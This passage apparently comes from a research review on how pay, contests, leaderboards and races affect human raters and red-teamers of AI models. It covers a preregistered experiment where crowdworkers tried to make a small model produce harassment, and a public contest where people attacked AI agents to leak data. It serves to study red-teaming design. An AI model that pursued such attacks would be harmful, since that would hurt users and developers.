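Cerasoli and colleagues also found that enjoyment still mattered when people were offered money. Its correlation with performance was 0.27 without incentives, 0.30 when incentives depended directly on performance, and 0.45 when they depended on it less directly. This suggests that rewards don't simply replace people's own motives, because enjoyment would then have mattered very little under direct incentives.

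More recent reviews disagree about whether money improves performance at all. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favor clear, expected results, they found that incentives had zero or tiny effects in almost every setting. Only laboratory experiments still showed a reliable benefit, with a partial correlation of 0.07, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in performance.

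A psychology review by Kim, Gerhart and Fang (2022) reached the more favorable conclusion that incentives improve performance. Cala and colleagues point out that 83% of the estimates in that review came from laboratories, and that it did not correct for publication bias. An earlier psychology meta-analysis, by Weibel and colleagues (2010), found that incentives hurt performance on interesting tasks.

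Cala and colleagues found an average effect near zero, whereas the gains at Safelite, the windshield company, were large. The difference can be explained by the mix of activities they pooled, which included school grades, blood donations, games and ordinary work. A windshield installer who tries harder fits more windshields, but a student who tries harder may not know how to get a better grade. Red-teaming seems closer to the student's position, at least for beginners. Nothing in the reviews suggests that workers will become much less careful or perform much better when a buyer adds a bonus, but the reviews contain very little evidence about quality that nobody scores.

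### Paying journal referees

Academic referees check manuscripts for errors and recommend whether to publish them, usually unpaid and out of duty or interest. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. One group had the usual six weeks to report, and another had four. Referees in the cash group earned $100 if they met the four-week deadline. The last group was told that the journal would publish how long each referee took.

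The shorter deadline alone cut referees' median review time from 48 days to 36. Cash cut it by about another eight days, with most of the effect in the week before the deadline. Publishing referees' times cut it by only two or three days. This worked best on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash.

The payments made referees faster, with little or no change in the quality of their reports, which Chetty and colleagues judged by length and by whether the editor followed the recommendation. The treatments also had little effect on how many people agreed to review, or on how quickly they reviewed for other journals. After the payments ended, the referees who had received them were no slower than those who had been given only the four-week deadline.

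This experiment directly tested two worrying predictions from the theory, and neither held. The journal paid referees for speed but not for thoroughness, which gave them a reason to skim. They were also volunteers with reputations to protect, the sort of people whose motives money might weaken. The sample was far larger than in a typical psychology experiment, and the referees were doing real work.

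The measure of quality is the weak point, because an editor may follow a recommendation without noticing that the referee missed an error in the proof, and a long report can be careless. A stricter test would plant known errors in manuscripts and count how many the referees caught, much as buyers of ratings use gold questions, whose answers they already know. Referees also have much more to lose by skimming than anonymous raters on a labeling platform, because editors know the referees' names and may later handle their papers.

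Medical editors have since tried larger payments. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered some reviewers $250 per review and others nothing. About half of the invitations that offered payment led to a completed review, compared with about 42% of the others, and the paid reviews arrived roughly a day sooner. The quality of the reviews did not differ noticeably. To get this modest increase in completed reviews, the journal also paid for many that it would have received for free.

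In the two trials, cash made refereeing somewhat faster or more frequent and did not obviously make it worse. The trials do not show that cash makes refereeing better, since neither journal paid for quality. A developer that wants its evaluators to think harder cannot assume that a completion fee will achieve this.

### Rewards for originality

Red-teamers also need to invent new attacks, and a reward might push them toward safe, familiar ones. *Incentives and Creativity in Groups* (Sarrazin, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on this kind of problem, from a laboratory experiment with 640 participants in Mainz and Frankfurt. In the experiment, 480 participants worked in groups of three to come up with two-word clues that would lead a stranger to a target word, without using the most obvious associations. Group members first worked alone, then commented on each other's clues,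 revised them and chose one to submit. The other 160 participants tried to guess the target words.

Sarrazin compared flat pay with three contests. In each contest, five groups competed for bonuses of €15, €10, €7, €5 and €3 per person, on top of a €5 fee. The first contest ranked groups by how many valid clues they produced, the second by whether the guesser found the word, and the third by how original the submitted clue was, which a computer measured as the distance in meaning between the clue and the target. Participants in the contests earned €13 on average, the same as those on flat pay, so differences in the results reflect how the money was awarded rather than the amount.

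Groups in the contest that rewarded originality scored about the same for originality as groups on flat pay and put in no more measurable effort, although their clues were easier to guess. Paying for quality raised quality from 0.90 to about 1.16 on a scale from 0 to 3. Paying for quantity raised the number of clues per round from about 5.4 to 7.2 and made the average clue about 0.3 standard deviations more original.

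The quantity reward produced the largest share of clues that were both original and effective, which is what a buyer would want. Sarrazin called a submitted clue innovative if it ranked in the top quarter for originality and the guesser still found the word. About 11% of submissions met that test under the quantity reward, compared with 4.6% under flat pay. The quality reward had a smaller and less certain effect, and Sarrazin could not distinguish the effect of the originality reward from chance.

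Paying for volume probably encouraged originality because participants who kept going ran out of obvious answers. Their first ideas were the most conventional, and each further clue was about 1.5 points more original than the one before, on a scale where most clues scored between 40 and 80. Participants paid for originality may not have known how to raise a score based on distances between words. Sarrazin also mentions crowding out as a possible explanation, but the experiment had no later unpaid round to test it.

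This result, which runs against the expectation that counting output lowers its quality, has some support elsewhere. According to Sarrazin, Laske and colleagues (2024) found that paying for any idea produced at least as many innovative ones as paying extra for quality or originality. But a count is only useful if it excludes repeats, and a red-teamer can reword an old attack to earn another point, whereas a clue-writer has to write a new clue. Rewarding quantity seems most promising where the organizer pays once for each distinct kind of attack and somebody can decide what counts as distinct.

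Some of the loss of originality had nothing to do with pay. Average scores fell from 61.8 when people worked alone to 60.8 after feedback, and the clues that groups submitted averaged 59.4. Scores fell under every form of reward, including the one for originality. Sarrazin suggests that groups either failed to recognize their most original ideas or distrusted them. A red team that meets to choose its best findings could discard its strangest ones in the same way, and a larger prize would not help if the members did not realize they were doing so.

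### Paid raters and volunteer red-teamers

Some of this evidence is less relevant to raters who already work for pay, since buyers have little reason to care whether raters would label data in their free time. Changes to raters' pay are the greater risk. If the Haifa result holds, adding a bonus of a few cents to a wage could do more harm than good. Ending a bonus could lower output or care, as it seems to have done at the festival and in the cookie tasting. These findings are all tentative, and none is a reason to avoid bonuses large enough for workers to take seriously.

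Rewards can also improve the work of salaried employees. Sarrazin describes a field experiment by Gibbs and colleagues (2017) at a large technology company that encouraged its employees to suggest improvements. Rewards raised the quality of the ideas. More employees took part, but each submitted fewer ideas, so the total did not change.

The old puzzle experiments matter more for hobbyists who attack models out of curiosity. A developer benefits when these hobbyists return unprompted, which is the behavior Deci, Koestner and Ryan measured as free time spent on the task. Their results suggest that a temporary bounty could leave a developer with fewer unpaid testers than before, even if every report submitted during the bounty was good. The donation experiment suggests that a token payment may also discourage people while it is still available.

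The main evidence against the idea that payment weakens motivation is the experiment with referees, who did not slow down when the $100 payments stopped. It was larger and more realistic than most of the puzzle studies. But editors invite referees personally, and the profession expects its members to review. Hobbyists have no such obligation and can stop whenever they like. A developer would learn most about hobbyists by offering a bounty to a random half of its regular volunteers and counting how many in each half still send reports six months after the bounty closes.

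## What do contests and leaderboards do to effort, risk and originality?

Adding rivals to a contest tends to make the average entrant's work slightly worse, but the best entry may be as good or better. More rivals therefore suit a buyer who needs only the best entry, such as one working jailbreak, more than a buyer who uses everyone's work, as in preference labeling. The evidence comes from programmers, designers, salespeople, students and biologists, not from red-teamers or raters. Some of it is unusually good because computers scored the work or the number of rivals varied by chance.

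### The number of rivals

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Software tested their programs and gave correct ones more points the earlier they were submitted. TopCoder split the several hundred entrants in each event into "rooms" of at most 20, and entrants competed within their room for rank and sometimes cash.

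Every room in an event got the same problems, so the researchers could compare rooms that differed only in which people competed and how many. The number of people per room varied largely by accident, because entrants rarely divided evenly into rooms and some didn't show up. The data covered 645 problems and 9,661 contests, where a contest is one room's attempt at one problem.

Each added rival lowered a room's average score, typically 283, by about 5 points, so a room of 20 averaged about 8% lower than a room of 15. But the top score fell by less than 1 point per added rival, which could easily be chance. More rivals gave each contestant less reason to try hard but also added chances of an exceptional answer, and these two effects roughly canceled out for the top score.

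The balance depended on the problem. About half the problems belonged to a single area, such as geometry or sorting, and had a standard method. In one, contestants had to work out how far a stack of overlapping playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Other problems combined several areas and had no obvious method. When TopCoder asked for the chance that players in a three-on-three basketball game would score, 338 people opened the problem and only 47 solved it.

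| Effect of one more rival | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in one area | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Problems combining areas | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

Extra rivals improved the best answer only when the problem combined areas of knowledge. The improvement was small, but the difference between the two kinds of problem was statistically clear. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that organizers should allow open entry only when nobody knows which approach will work. A search for new ways to hijack an agent probably meets that condition, while running a list of known jailbreaks against an updated model doesn't. But almost all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the results are weak evidence about contests with a thousand entrants.

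### Strong and weak contestants

In theory, the effect of a new rival should depend on a contestant's ability. A weak contestant had almost no chance of winning anyway, so she has little reason to change. A contestant in the middle has one more close competitor and may decide that extra effort isn't worthwhile. The strongest contestant can usually win without trying very hard, but a larger field makes it more likely that someone else will do well, so she has to work harder to stay ahead. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* uses similar reasoning to correct an earlier theory that predicted every contestant would try less hard as more people entered.

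*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) covers 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes and 2,775 participants. TopCoder assigned contestants to rooms at random and had already rated their skill from past results. When the number of people in a room rose from 17 to 19, the weakest contestants scored about the same, those in the middle scored lower and the most skilled scored higher. More than 95% of the observations came from people below the skill level at which extra rivals began to help.

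This is bad for an organizer who wants a large community to work carefully, but much better for one who mainly wants the best few attackers to try their hardest. The winner of a crowded contest can produce excellent work even when most entrants have eased off, so the organizer may wrongly conclude that the contest motivated everyone.

A very strong rival can discourage people even when the field is small. Boudreau and colleagues cite studies in which people performed worse when competing against a "superstar", as well as a sales contest in which leaders relaxed as their lead grew. If one entrant takes a large early lead in a red-teaming contest that lasts for weeks, both the leader and the others may slow down. Weekly challenges that start everyone from zero, like those on Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, may reduce this problem, although a permanent ranking alongside them could bring it back.

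### Originality

Contestants also choose between improving an idea that already works and trying something new. In *Creativity Under Fire* (2020), the economist Daniel Gross examined this choice in online contests for commercial logos. Clients rated designs with up to five stars during the contest, so designers had some idea of how they stood. Gross used image-comparison software to measure how much each new design differed from its designer's earlier work.

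Designers who had earned a top rating and faced no strong rival mostly reworked the successful design. A strong rival made them more likely to try something different, because a small improvement might no longer be enough to win. But when competition became heavy, many stopped submitting.

Sarrazin's experiment, in which a contest that rewarded original clues didn't make them more original, compared a contest with flat pay. Gross compared designers who were already in a contest and faced more or less pressure, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Gross's designers could also see from their ratings when their current idea wasn't good enough. Red-teamers who see only that an attack succeeded can't tell this, and may keep rewording the attack until they see from a rival's score that rewording won't win.

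### Exaggerated forecasts

When only first place wins a prize, contestants can gain by taking risks that make their work worse on average. Forecasting is a clear example, and it matters to evaluators who must estimate, for instance, how likely a model is to fail a safety test.

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening. The organizer penalizes each forecast by the square of its error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 expects a penalty of

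0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Suppose ten forecasters each believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and each is penalised by the squared error of her forecast. A forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1, so she should tell the truth if she is paid according to her own score. But suppose the only reward is a prize for the lowest penalty, with ties broken at random. If all ten report 0.7, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them switches to 1, she beats the other nine whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 70%.

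The others will notice this too. In one stable outcome, seven forecasters report 1 and three report 0, although all ten still believe the probability is 0.7. Each then has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody can do better by switching. Anyone who went back to forecasting 0.7 would never win, because somebody else would always be exactly right. The average expected penalty doubles from 0.21 to 0.42.

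The ten forecasts still average 0.7, so a buyer who could see all of them might recover the truth, but one who trusted the winner would learn only that the winner had guessed correctly. When a contest has many questions, luck matters less and extreme forecasts are harder to sustain, but a contestant who needs to beat many equally well-informed rivals still has a reason to make forecasts that differ from theirs.

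Risk-taking can be useful. If a red-teamer abandons a reliable attack for a long shot, the buyer loses a few hours of her work if she fails, but learns about a fault that others might have missed if she succeeds. An exaggerated forecast has no such benefit, because the forecaster has discovered nothing and has only hidden what she believes.

### Rankings and leaderboards

People compete for rank even when no money depends on it. Only about a third of TopCoder's contests of this kind offered cash, and Boudreau and colleagues found that each added rival lowered average scores by about the same amount whether or not there was a cash prize. TopCoder's executives also saw little difference in performance between the two. But companies such as Google and Microsoft used TopCoder's ratings to judge job applicants, so the result doesn't show that people will work just as hard for a ranking that no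 employer cares about.

Iwan Barankay's *Rank Incentives* (2012) reports a three-year experiment with 1,754 furniture salespeople who earned commission on their own sales. All had previously received private reports of their rank. When Barankay stopped the reports for a random group, its sales rose by 11%, though only the men responded. Ranking did the most harm among people who could easily sell other brands, which suggests that those with a disappointing rank moved their effort to work that wasn't ranked.

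In *Rankings and Social Tournaments* (2011), Barankay found a similar effect among online crowdworkers, whose work is much closer to labeling. Workers who learned their rank were less likely to return for more work, and those who did return were less productive. Most people who see a ranking learn that they are not near the top. People who are sure of their ability may treat this as a challenge, but someone doing routine work for modest pay can leave.

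Leaderboards have done better in contests that people enter in order to compete. Kaggle hosts contests in which entrants build models to make predictions from data, and it ranks their scores publicly during the contest. A leaderboard could discourage people who see that they are far behind, or encourage those who see that they are close. In *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2021), Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall used Kaggle records to estimate how contestants decide whether to continue. They also ran an experiment in which some student contests had a leaderboard and others did not. Both approaches suggested that leaderboards improved results on average.

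The effect of a ranking may depend on who sees it and what they can do about it, which would reconcile these findings. Kaggle contestants had chosen to compete and could submit again after seeing their rank, whereas the salespeople and crowdworkers had come to do a job. A leaderboard therefore seems better suited to a red-teaming contest than to a pool of hourly raters. Kaggle also discourages gaming by calculating final ranks from data that the public leaderboard does not use, so a model tuned only to climb the leaderboard may fall in the final ranking.

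### Sabotage and cheating

When rank matters, making a rival look worse is as useful as doing better. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm tested this in *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010). They paid participants to prepare letters and envelopes, either by the piece or through a contest. When participants could not affect one another's results, they did more work in the contest. When they judged each other's output, contestants marked their rivals down. People who expected to be marked down also worked less, presumably because they did not trust the contest to recognize good work.

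In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2014), Charness, Masclet and Villeval gave participants a flat wage. Telling participants how they ranked raised their effort, even though rank did not affect their pay. But some then paid out of their own earnings to damage other people's work or inflate their own score. Performance fell sharply once sabotage was possible.

Both experiments made sabotage easy, which let researchers observe it but means the results don't measure how common it is in real contests. Organizers can still use the results to identify contest designs that allow sabotage. Red-teamers who vote on each other's findings, or judge how severe a rival's attack is, would have the same opportunity as the envelope-stuffers. Entrants have far less scope to hurt one another when each attacks their own copy of a model and outside judges evaluate the attacks.

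TopCoder made use of the hostility by rewarding contestants for finding real faults in each other's programs. After the programming phase, they had 15 minutes to examine rivals' programs and submit tests they thought would break them. If a test succeeded, the challenger gained 50 points and the rival lost all the points for that problem. If it failed, the challenger lost 25 points. The software then added each successful test to the set it ran on everyone's programs.

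### Races to be first

Rewarding only the first to finish, as when a bounty pays only the first person to report a fault, also creates pressure to rush, because someone who stops to check her work may get nothing for it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this pressure among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Unlike red-teaming and preference labeling, structural biology has a measure of how well each person did the work that does not depend on how important the result was.

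To find a protein's shape, a scientist usually grows crystals of it, exposes them to X-rays and builds a model that fits the resulting data. Better crystals and more rounds of adjustment generally give a better model. The scientist then deposits the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that calculates or checks several measures of quality, so scientists cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures: how detailed the X-ray data is, how well the model predicts data the scientist set aside, and how many of the model's angles are physically unrealistic.

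In their model, a scientist who works on a project for time m can expect credit worth

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂].

P is the project's potential, and Q(m) is the share of it that she achieves. The chance that she finishes first is π, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of credit for finishing first and second. The term at the front reduces the value of credit that arrives late. Working longer raises Q but lowers π, so she has to trade quality against the risk of losing the race. Potential multiplies the whole expression, so a more important project changes how long she works only by attracting rivals, who make each extra week riskier.

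The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their hastiest work on the most important proteins. Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts known in advance, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They counted a project as a race if a second team had deposited its own structure before the first team's became public.

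Excluding a group of government-funded projects, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, against a base rate of about 6%. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, which is a large difference.

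Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, in case promising proteins are harder to solve. The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. Because careless laboratories might also choose fashionable projects, they compared projects run by the same scientist. A gap of about half a standard deviation remained, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear.

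A better test of competition's effect is to compare the government-funded "structural genomics" groups with other scientists. These groups set out to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and cared less about being first. They published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. The two groups did work of similar quality on unpromising proteins. As proteins became more promising, quality fell much faster among the scientists competing for credit, leaving them about 0.4 standard deviations further behind on promising proteins. Any unmeasured difficulty in working on promising proteins should have affected both groups, so competition is the likelier explanation for the extra decline.

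Projects that turned out to be in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was practically the same, which fits less well with Hill and Stein's account. They reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that the races visible afterward are a poor measure of that fear. This reply is reasonable but only partly satisfying, because the same measure did predict faster work. Their case rests mainly on the comparison with the government-funded groups and on a survey experiment.

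In the survey, researchers asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and randomly varied whether another team was probably working on it too. The 309 respondents expected to spend 17 months on the project without a rival and 11 months with one. With a rival, they also planned slightly fewer checks. An overall index of care fell by 3.4%, and their willingness to repeat the main experiment or run additional ones fell by 5% to 10%. Most of the other sciences in a larger survey showed a similar pattern. Only about one in ten of the biologists contacted replied, and people may not admit how much less careful they would be.

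*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), by the same researchers, found that teams that lost these races received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. A race can therefore lower quality even when second place still receives substantial credit. A bounty that pays nothing for a duplicate report penalizes the loser more heavily.

Other scientists later redo the same structures and close about three quarters of the quality gap, but the best version arrives on average four years after the first. A better structure usually needs new crystals and a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The higher figure counts every repeated structure, including many that did not improve on the original.

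Rushed red-teaming may be easier to repair. If someone reports a jailbreak after a single success, the developer's staff can run the same prompt a hundred times without starting over. This is harder if the report omits the settings or earlier conversation that made the attack work. Hill and Stein note that haste lowers quality only where quality comes from steady work rather than sudden breakthroughs. Finding a new attack may depend on sudden insight, but working out how reliably it succeeds, and why, takes patience. A red-teamer who fears being second has good reason to skip that work.

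Structural biologists once had an informal custom that discouraged rushing. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left it to finish the job. Teams still competed to grow the crystals, which was the uncertain part, but the winner could take as long as it needed for the careful work that followed. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and scientists now tend to keep their projects secret.

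## Do paid red-teamers chase the findings that score?

Red-teamers respond to scoring rules, but paying for a quality doesn't always produce more of it. In two experiments with more than 1,000 people, a bonus for novel findings made the findings less harmful but no more novel. In public contests, some people have reused a successful attack wherever the rules would count it again. These near-copies seem to make up a small share of the successes, although nobody has measured this well.

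### Paying for novelty

In April and July 2025, Rehse, Valet and Walter ran two experiments to test their proposal to pay more for novel faults. They recruited 521 and then 554 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered both experiments, meaning that they published their hypotheses and planned main analyses in advance. *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026) gives the full results.

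Each participant held three chats with a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, and tried, using any approach they liked, to make it produce harassing text. The researchers chose this model because its weak safeguards would let ordinary people succeed often enough for differences between groups to show. An OpenAI classifier scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1, and the participant saw the score immediately.

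Everyone earned a fixed fee plus a bonus for their best reply in each chat. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two definitions of "best":

control bonus = B × harassment

treatment bonus = B × harassment × novelty

B is the same sum of money in both groups. To score novelty, software converted each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. It then measured the distance from the new reply to the most similar earlier reply that anyone in the same group had obtained. A score of 0 meant the two were nearly the same, and 1 meant they were as different as possible. If all the earlier replies were about politics, for example, a reply about sports would score high. Replies from a participant's current chat didn't count, so participants could refine an attack without lowering their own scores. Only the treatment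 group saw the novelty scores.

Because the formula multiplied the two scores, a very original but polite reply earned almost nothing, and a vicious copy of an earlier reply earned little. In principle, a developer wants red-teamers to seek replies that are both original and vicious.

The formula also cuts pay. Suppose that B is £1 and a reply scores 0.6 for harassment and 0.4 for novelty. Someone in the control group would earn 60p for it, and someone in the treatment group only 24p. If the treatment group did worse, its members might have made less effort because they were paid less. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which the novelty scale ran from 1 to 2. The same reply would then score 1.4 for novelty and earn 84p, so the treatment group always earned at least as much as the control group for an equally harassing reply. If novelty pay lowered performance in both experiments,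 low earnings could not be the whole explanation.

The new scale raised pay but weakened the incentive to be original. In April, raising a reply's novelty from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the bonus by 25%. In July, the same improvement took the score from 1.4 to 1.5 and increased the bonus by only 7%.

### Less harassment and no more novelty

The main outcome was novelty-weighted harassment, which is a reply's harassment score multiplied by its novelty score. Novelty was measured from 0 to 1 in both experiments. The researchers took each chat's highest-scoring reply on this measure and averaged those scores over each person's three chats. They predicted that the treatment group would do better, but it did worse in both experiments.

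| Average score | Control | Paid for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| April: novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| April: harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 |
| April: novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 |
| July: novelty-weighted harassment | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| July: harassment | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| July: novelty | 0.354 | 0.358 |

Novelty pay lowered harassment by 28% in April and 22% in July but barely changed novelty. The fall in harassment is well established, since chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time in either experiment. The evidence on the combined score is weaker, because the corresponding figures are 5% and 7%. Walter also reports smaller figures from tests that look only for harm, but the researchers had predicted a benefit, so tests that allow for either effect are fairer. Still, two separate experiments gave nearly the same result.

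The control group earned nothing for novelty, yet its replies were about as novel as those of people who were paid for it. The multitask theory predicts that people will neglect unscored work, so the control group's replies should have been less novel. Neither experiment included a group without a performance bonus, so paying for harassment may still have narrowed the search. If it did, adding novelty to the score did not widen it again. Sarrazin's contest for original clues had a similar result.

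The treatment group varied its prompts slightly more. The average prompt also differed between the groups, but only by about 5% of the typical distance between a prompt and its group's average. These small changes in the prompts did not lead to noticeably more novel replies from the model.

### Effort and attention

Reduced effort, at least as measured by messages and words, can't be the main cause of the poor results. In April, people in the treatment group stood to earn less and made a little less effort. They sent 8.5 messages per chat, compared with 9.3 in the control group, and wrote 111 words, compared with 130. In July, when they stood to earn more, they sent 9.5 messages, compared with 9.7, and wrote 150 words, compared with 136. Neither July difference was distinguishable from chance, but harassment still fell.

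The choice of approach doesn't explain much either. The researchers used a language model to sort participants' approaches into categories. Both groups favored much the same approaches, which were less effective than some less common ones. In most categories, though, an approach produced less harassment when the person using it was also trying to be novel. The treatment group also used slightly fewer approaches per chat (2.81 compared with 3.15 in April, and 2.99 compared with 3.23 in July), although a reward for exploration should have increased the number.

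Walter suggests that people struggled to pursue two goals at once, and the July results fit this explanation well. People in the treatment group could have ignored the novelty score, worked exactly as the control group did, and still earned about a third more than that group. Instead, they did worse on harassment and no better on novelty, which looks more like distraction than a deliberate trade-off.

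The novelty score may also have been too vague to help. Participants could see that a reply resembled earlier ones, but not which kinds of reply nobody had found yet. The experiments can't separate the effect of paying for novelty from the effect of displaying the score, because the treatment group had both. A third group that saw the score but earned nothing for it would show whether the extra number was itself a distraction.

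### Harmful replies and skilled participants

Most replies scored close to zero for harassment, and a developer has little use for a novel reply that does no harm, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only replies above a minimum harassment score. Among replies that scored at least 0.5, average novelty in April was 0.425 in the treatment group and 0.406 in the control group. In July, the averages were 0.419 and 0.403. The treatment group's average was also higher at most other thresholds. Walter concludes that paying for novelty can broaden red-teamers' search, but only among replies that are harmful enough to matter, and recommends setting a quality floor before rewarding novelty.

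This is a useful lead but weaker evidence than the main result. Novelty rose by only 4% to 5%, and the incentive affected which replies passed the threshold, so those that passed no longer came from comparable groups. The average also doesn't show how many replies passed, so an organizer could end up with slightly more varied harmful replies but fewer of them. In July, even the replies that scored at least 0.5 were less harassing in the treatment group (0.752 compared with 0.781), so more failures weren't the only problem.

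The half of participants who earned the larger bonuses produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment, and paying for novelty didn't increase the total in either half. Walter infers that recruiting skilled red-teamers matters more than adjusting their incentives. That may well be true, but the researchers split participants by their earnings in the experiment itself, so the top half was bound to contribute more. Some of those people may have been lucky or persistent rather than skilled. A better test would measure ability beforehand, as TopCoder did with its programmers.

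Whether novelty pay is worthwhile also depends on its cost. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) reported in an earlier draft of *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* that novelty pay produced more novelty-weighted harassment per euro of bonus in the first experiment, but not in the second. In April, the treatment group did worse but was also cheaper. A buyer with a fixed bonus budget might therefore have preferred the novelty rule, although counting the fixed fees as well would shrink its advantage.

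These experiments are the most direct evidence on how a scoring rule affects human red-teamers, but they cover a narrow case. The participants were crowdworkers who spent about half an hour on the task, and professionals might handle two goals better. The crowdworkers attacked one old model with weak safeguards and looked for one kind of harm. The classifier could give a high score to a reply that no developer would bother to fix. Everyone earned a performance bonus, so the experiments can't show whether either way of paying for findings is better than flat pay.

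### The wording of the task

The treatment group also read different instructions, because theirs had to explain two scores instead of one. When an organizer changes a reward, the task description usually changes too, and the new description alone may affect what red-teamers find.

Feffer and colleagues tested how much the wording of instructions matters by using an AI model as the attacker. They took the instructions from five real exercises for human red-teamers and rewrote each nine ways, naming one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set, and the researchers used them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks. Another AI model judged the responses, of which 20,812 were usable.

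| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by 1.31. The five targets included the Mistral model from the novelty experiments. The success rate against it for harms to autonomy fell from 24% to 14% and then 10% as the instructions named the harm more precisely. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a stronger attacker.

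The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the kind of harm and the level of detail. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. More importantly, the attackers were AI models, and people may react differently to the same wording. A definition might make an AI attacker more cautious but help a confused newcomer.

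Even so, the simulations are a reason to distrust simple comparisons between contests. If a new contest has a larger prize pool, rewritten rules and a higher success rate, the larger prize pool may not have caused the higher rate. An experiment on pay should keep the task description as similar as possible across pay levels, and an organizer who reports a success rate should publish the instructions with it.

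### A contest that counted successes

Public contests have grown quickly. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots for points at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Gray Swan held its first contest in the autumn of 2024, when 631 people made about 100,000 attempts for a share of $40,000. In the spring of 2025, its contest with the UK AI Security Institute drew about 1.8 million attempts.

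Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyzed that second contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, whose names the organizers hid. They tried to make the agents misbehave in 44 specific ways, such as revealing another patient's medical records, and the organizers released new targets in four weekly waves. About 62,000 of some 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3%. Automated judges ruled on each submission immediately, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

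The rules that Gray Swan published divided the $171,800 prize pool as follows:

| Prize | Total | How people earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | $86,000 | Most successes, in a single wave or overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | An equal share for each success |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | Being first to break a model on every target in a wave |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | Most examples of a model refusing a harmless request |
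| Newcomers | $5,000 | Being among the first 50 new entrants to succeed |

About three quarters of the prize money depended on the number of successes, and most of the rest depended on being early. Only the prize for needless refusals, 6% of the total, required a person's entries to be "meaningfully distinct from each other".

The rules let each person score only once per target on each model, so rewording an attack that had already worked there earned nothing. But the same attack could score again on another target or model, so one that worked everywhere could in principle have scored hundreds of times. Two people who independently found the same attack each received full credit. The organizers banned entrants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the contest, so entrants could not know which findings were already common.

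In the final standings published by Gray Swan (2025), the top five people had exactly 924 successes each. That is the score for breaking 21 models on all 44 targets, so they had probably run out of combinations to break. Speed then decided their order, so their ranking measured only how quickly they finished, not how much they could find. An unusual attack on a target they had already broken would have added nothing to their score.

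The leaders earned only part of their prize money from the rankings. The winner of the overall ranking received $2,000 for first place and $7,332 in total, while the person in fourth place received $9,262. The top ten won about 31% of the prize money, and 161 people won something. Most entrants won no money, though they may have gained enjoyment, experience or reputation.

Under the count-based score, entrants kept attacking harder models even though a success on an easier one was worth the same. They made 118,905 attempts against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about one in 62 of which succeeded, and 76,228 against Llama 3.3 70B, about one in 15 of which succeeded. Easy combinations earned points only once, so people who wanted more points had to move on to harder ones. Some of the extra attempts merely reflect that hard models take more tries to break, but they do show that people kept trying.

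### Repeated findings

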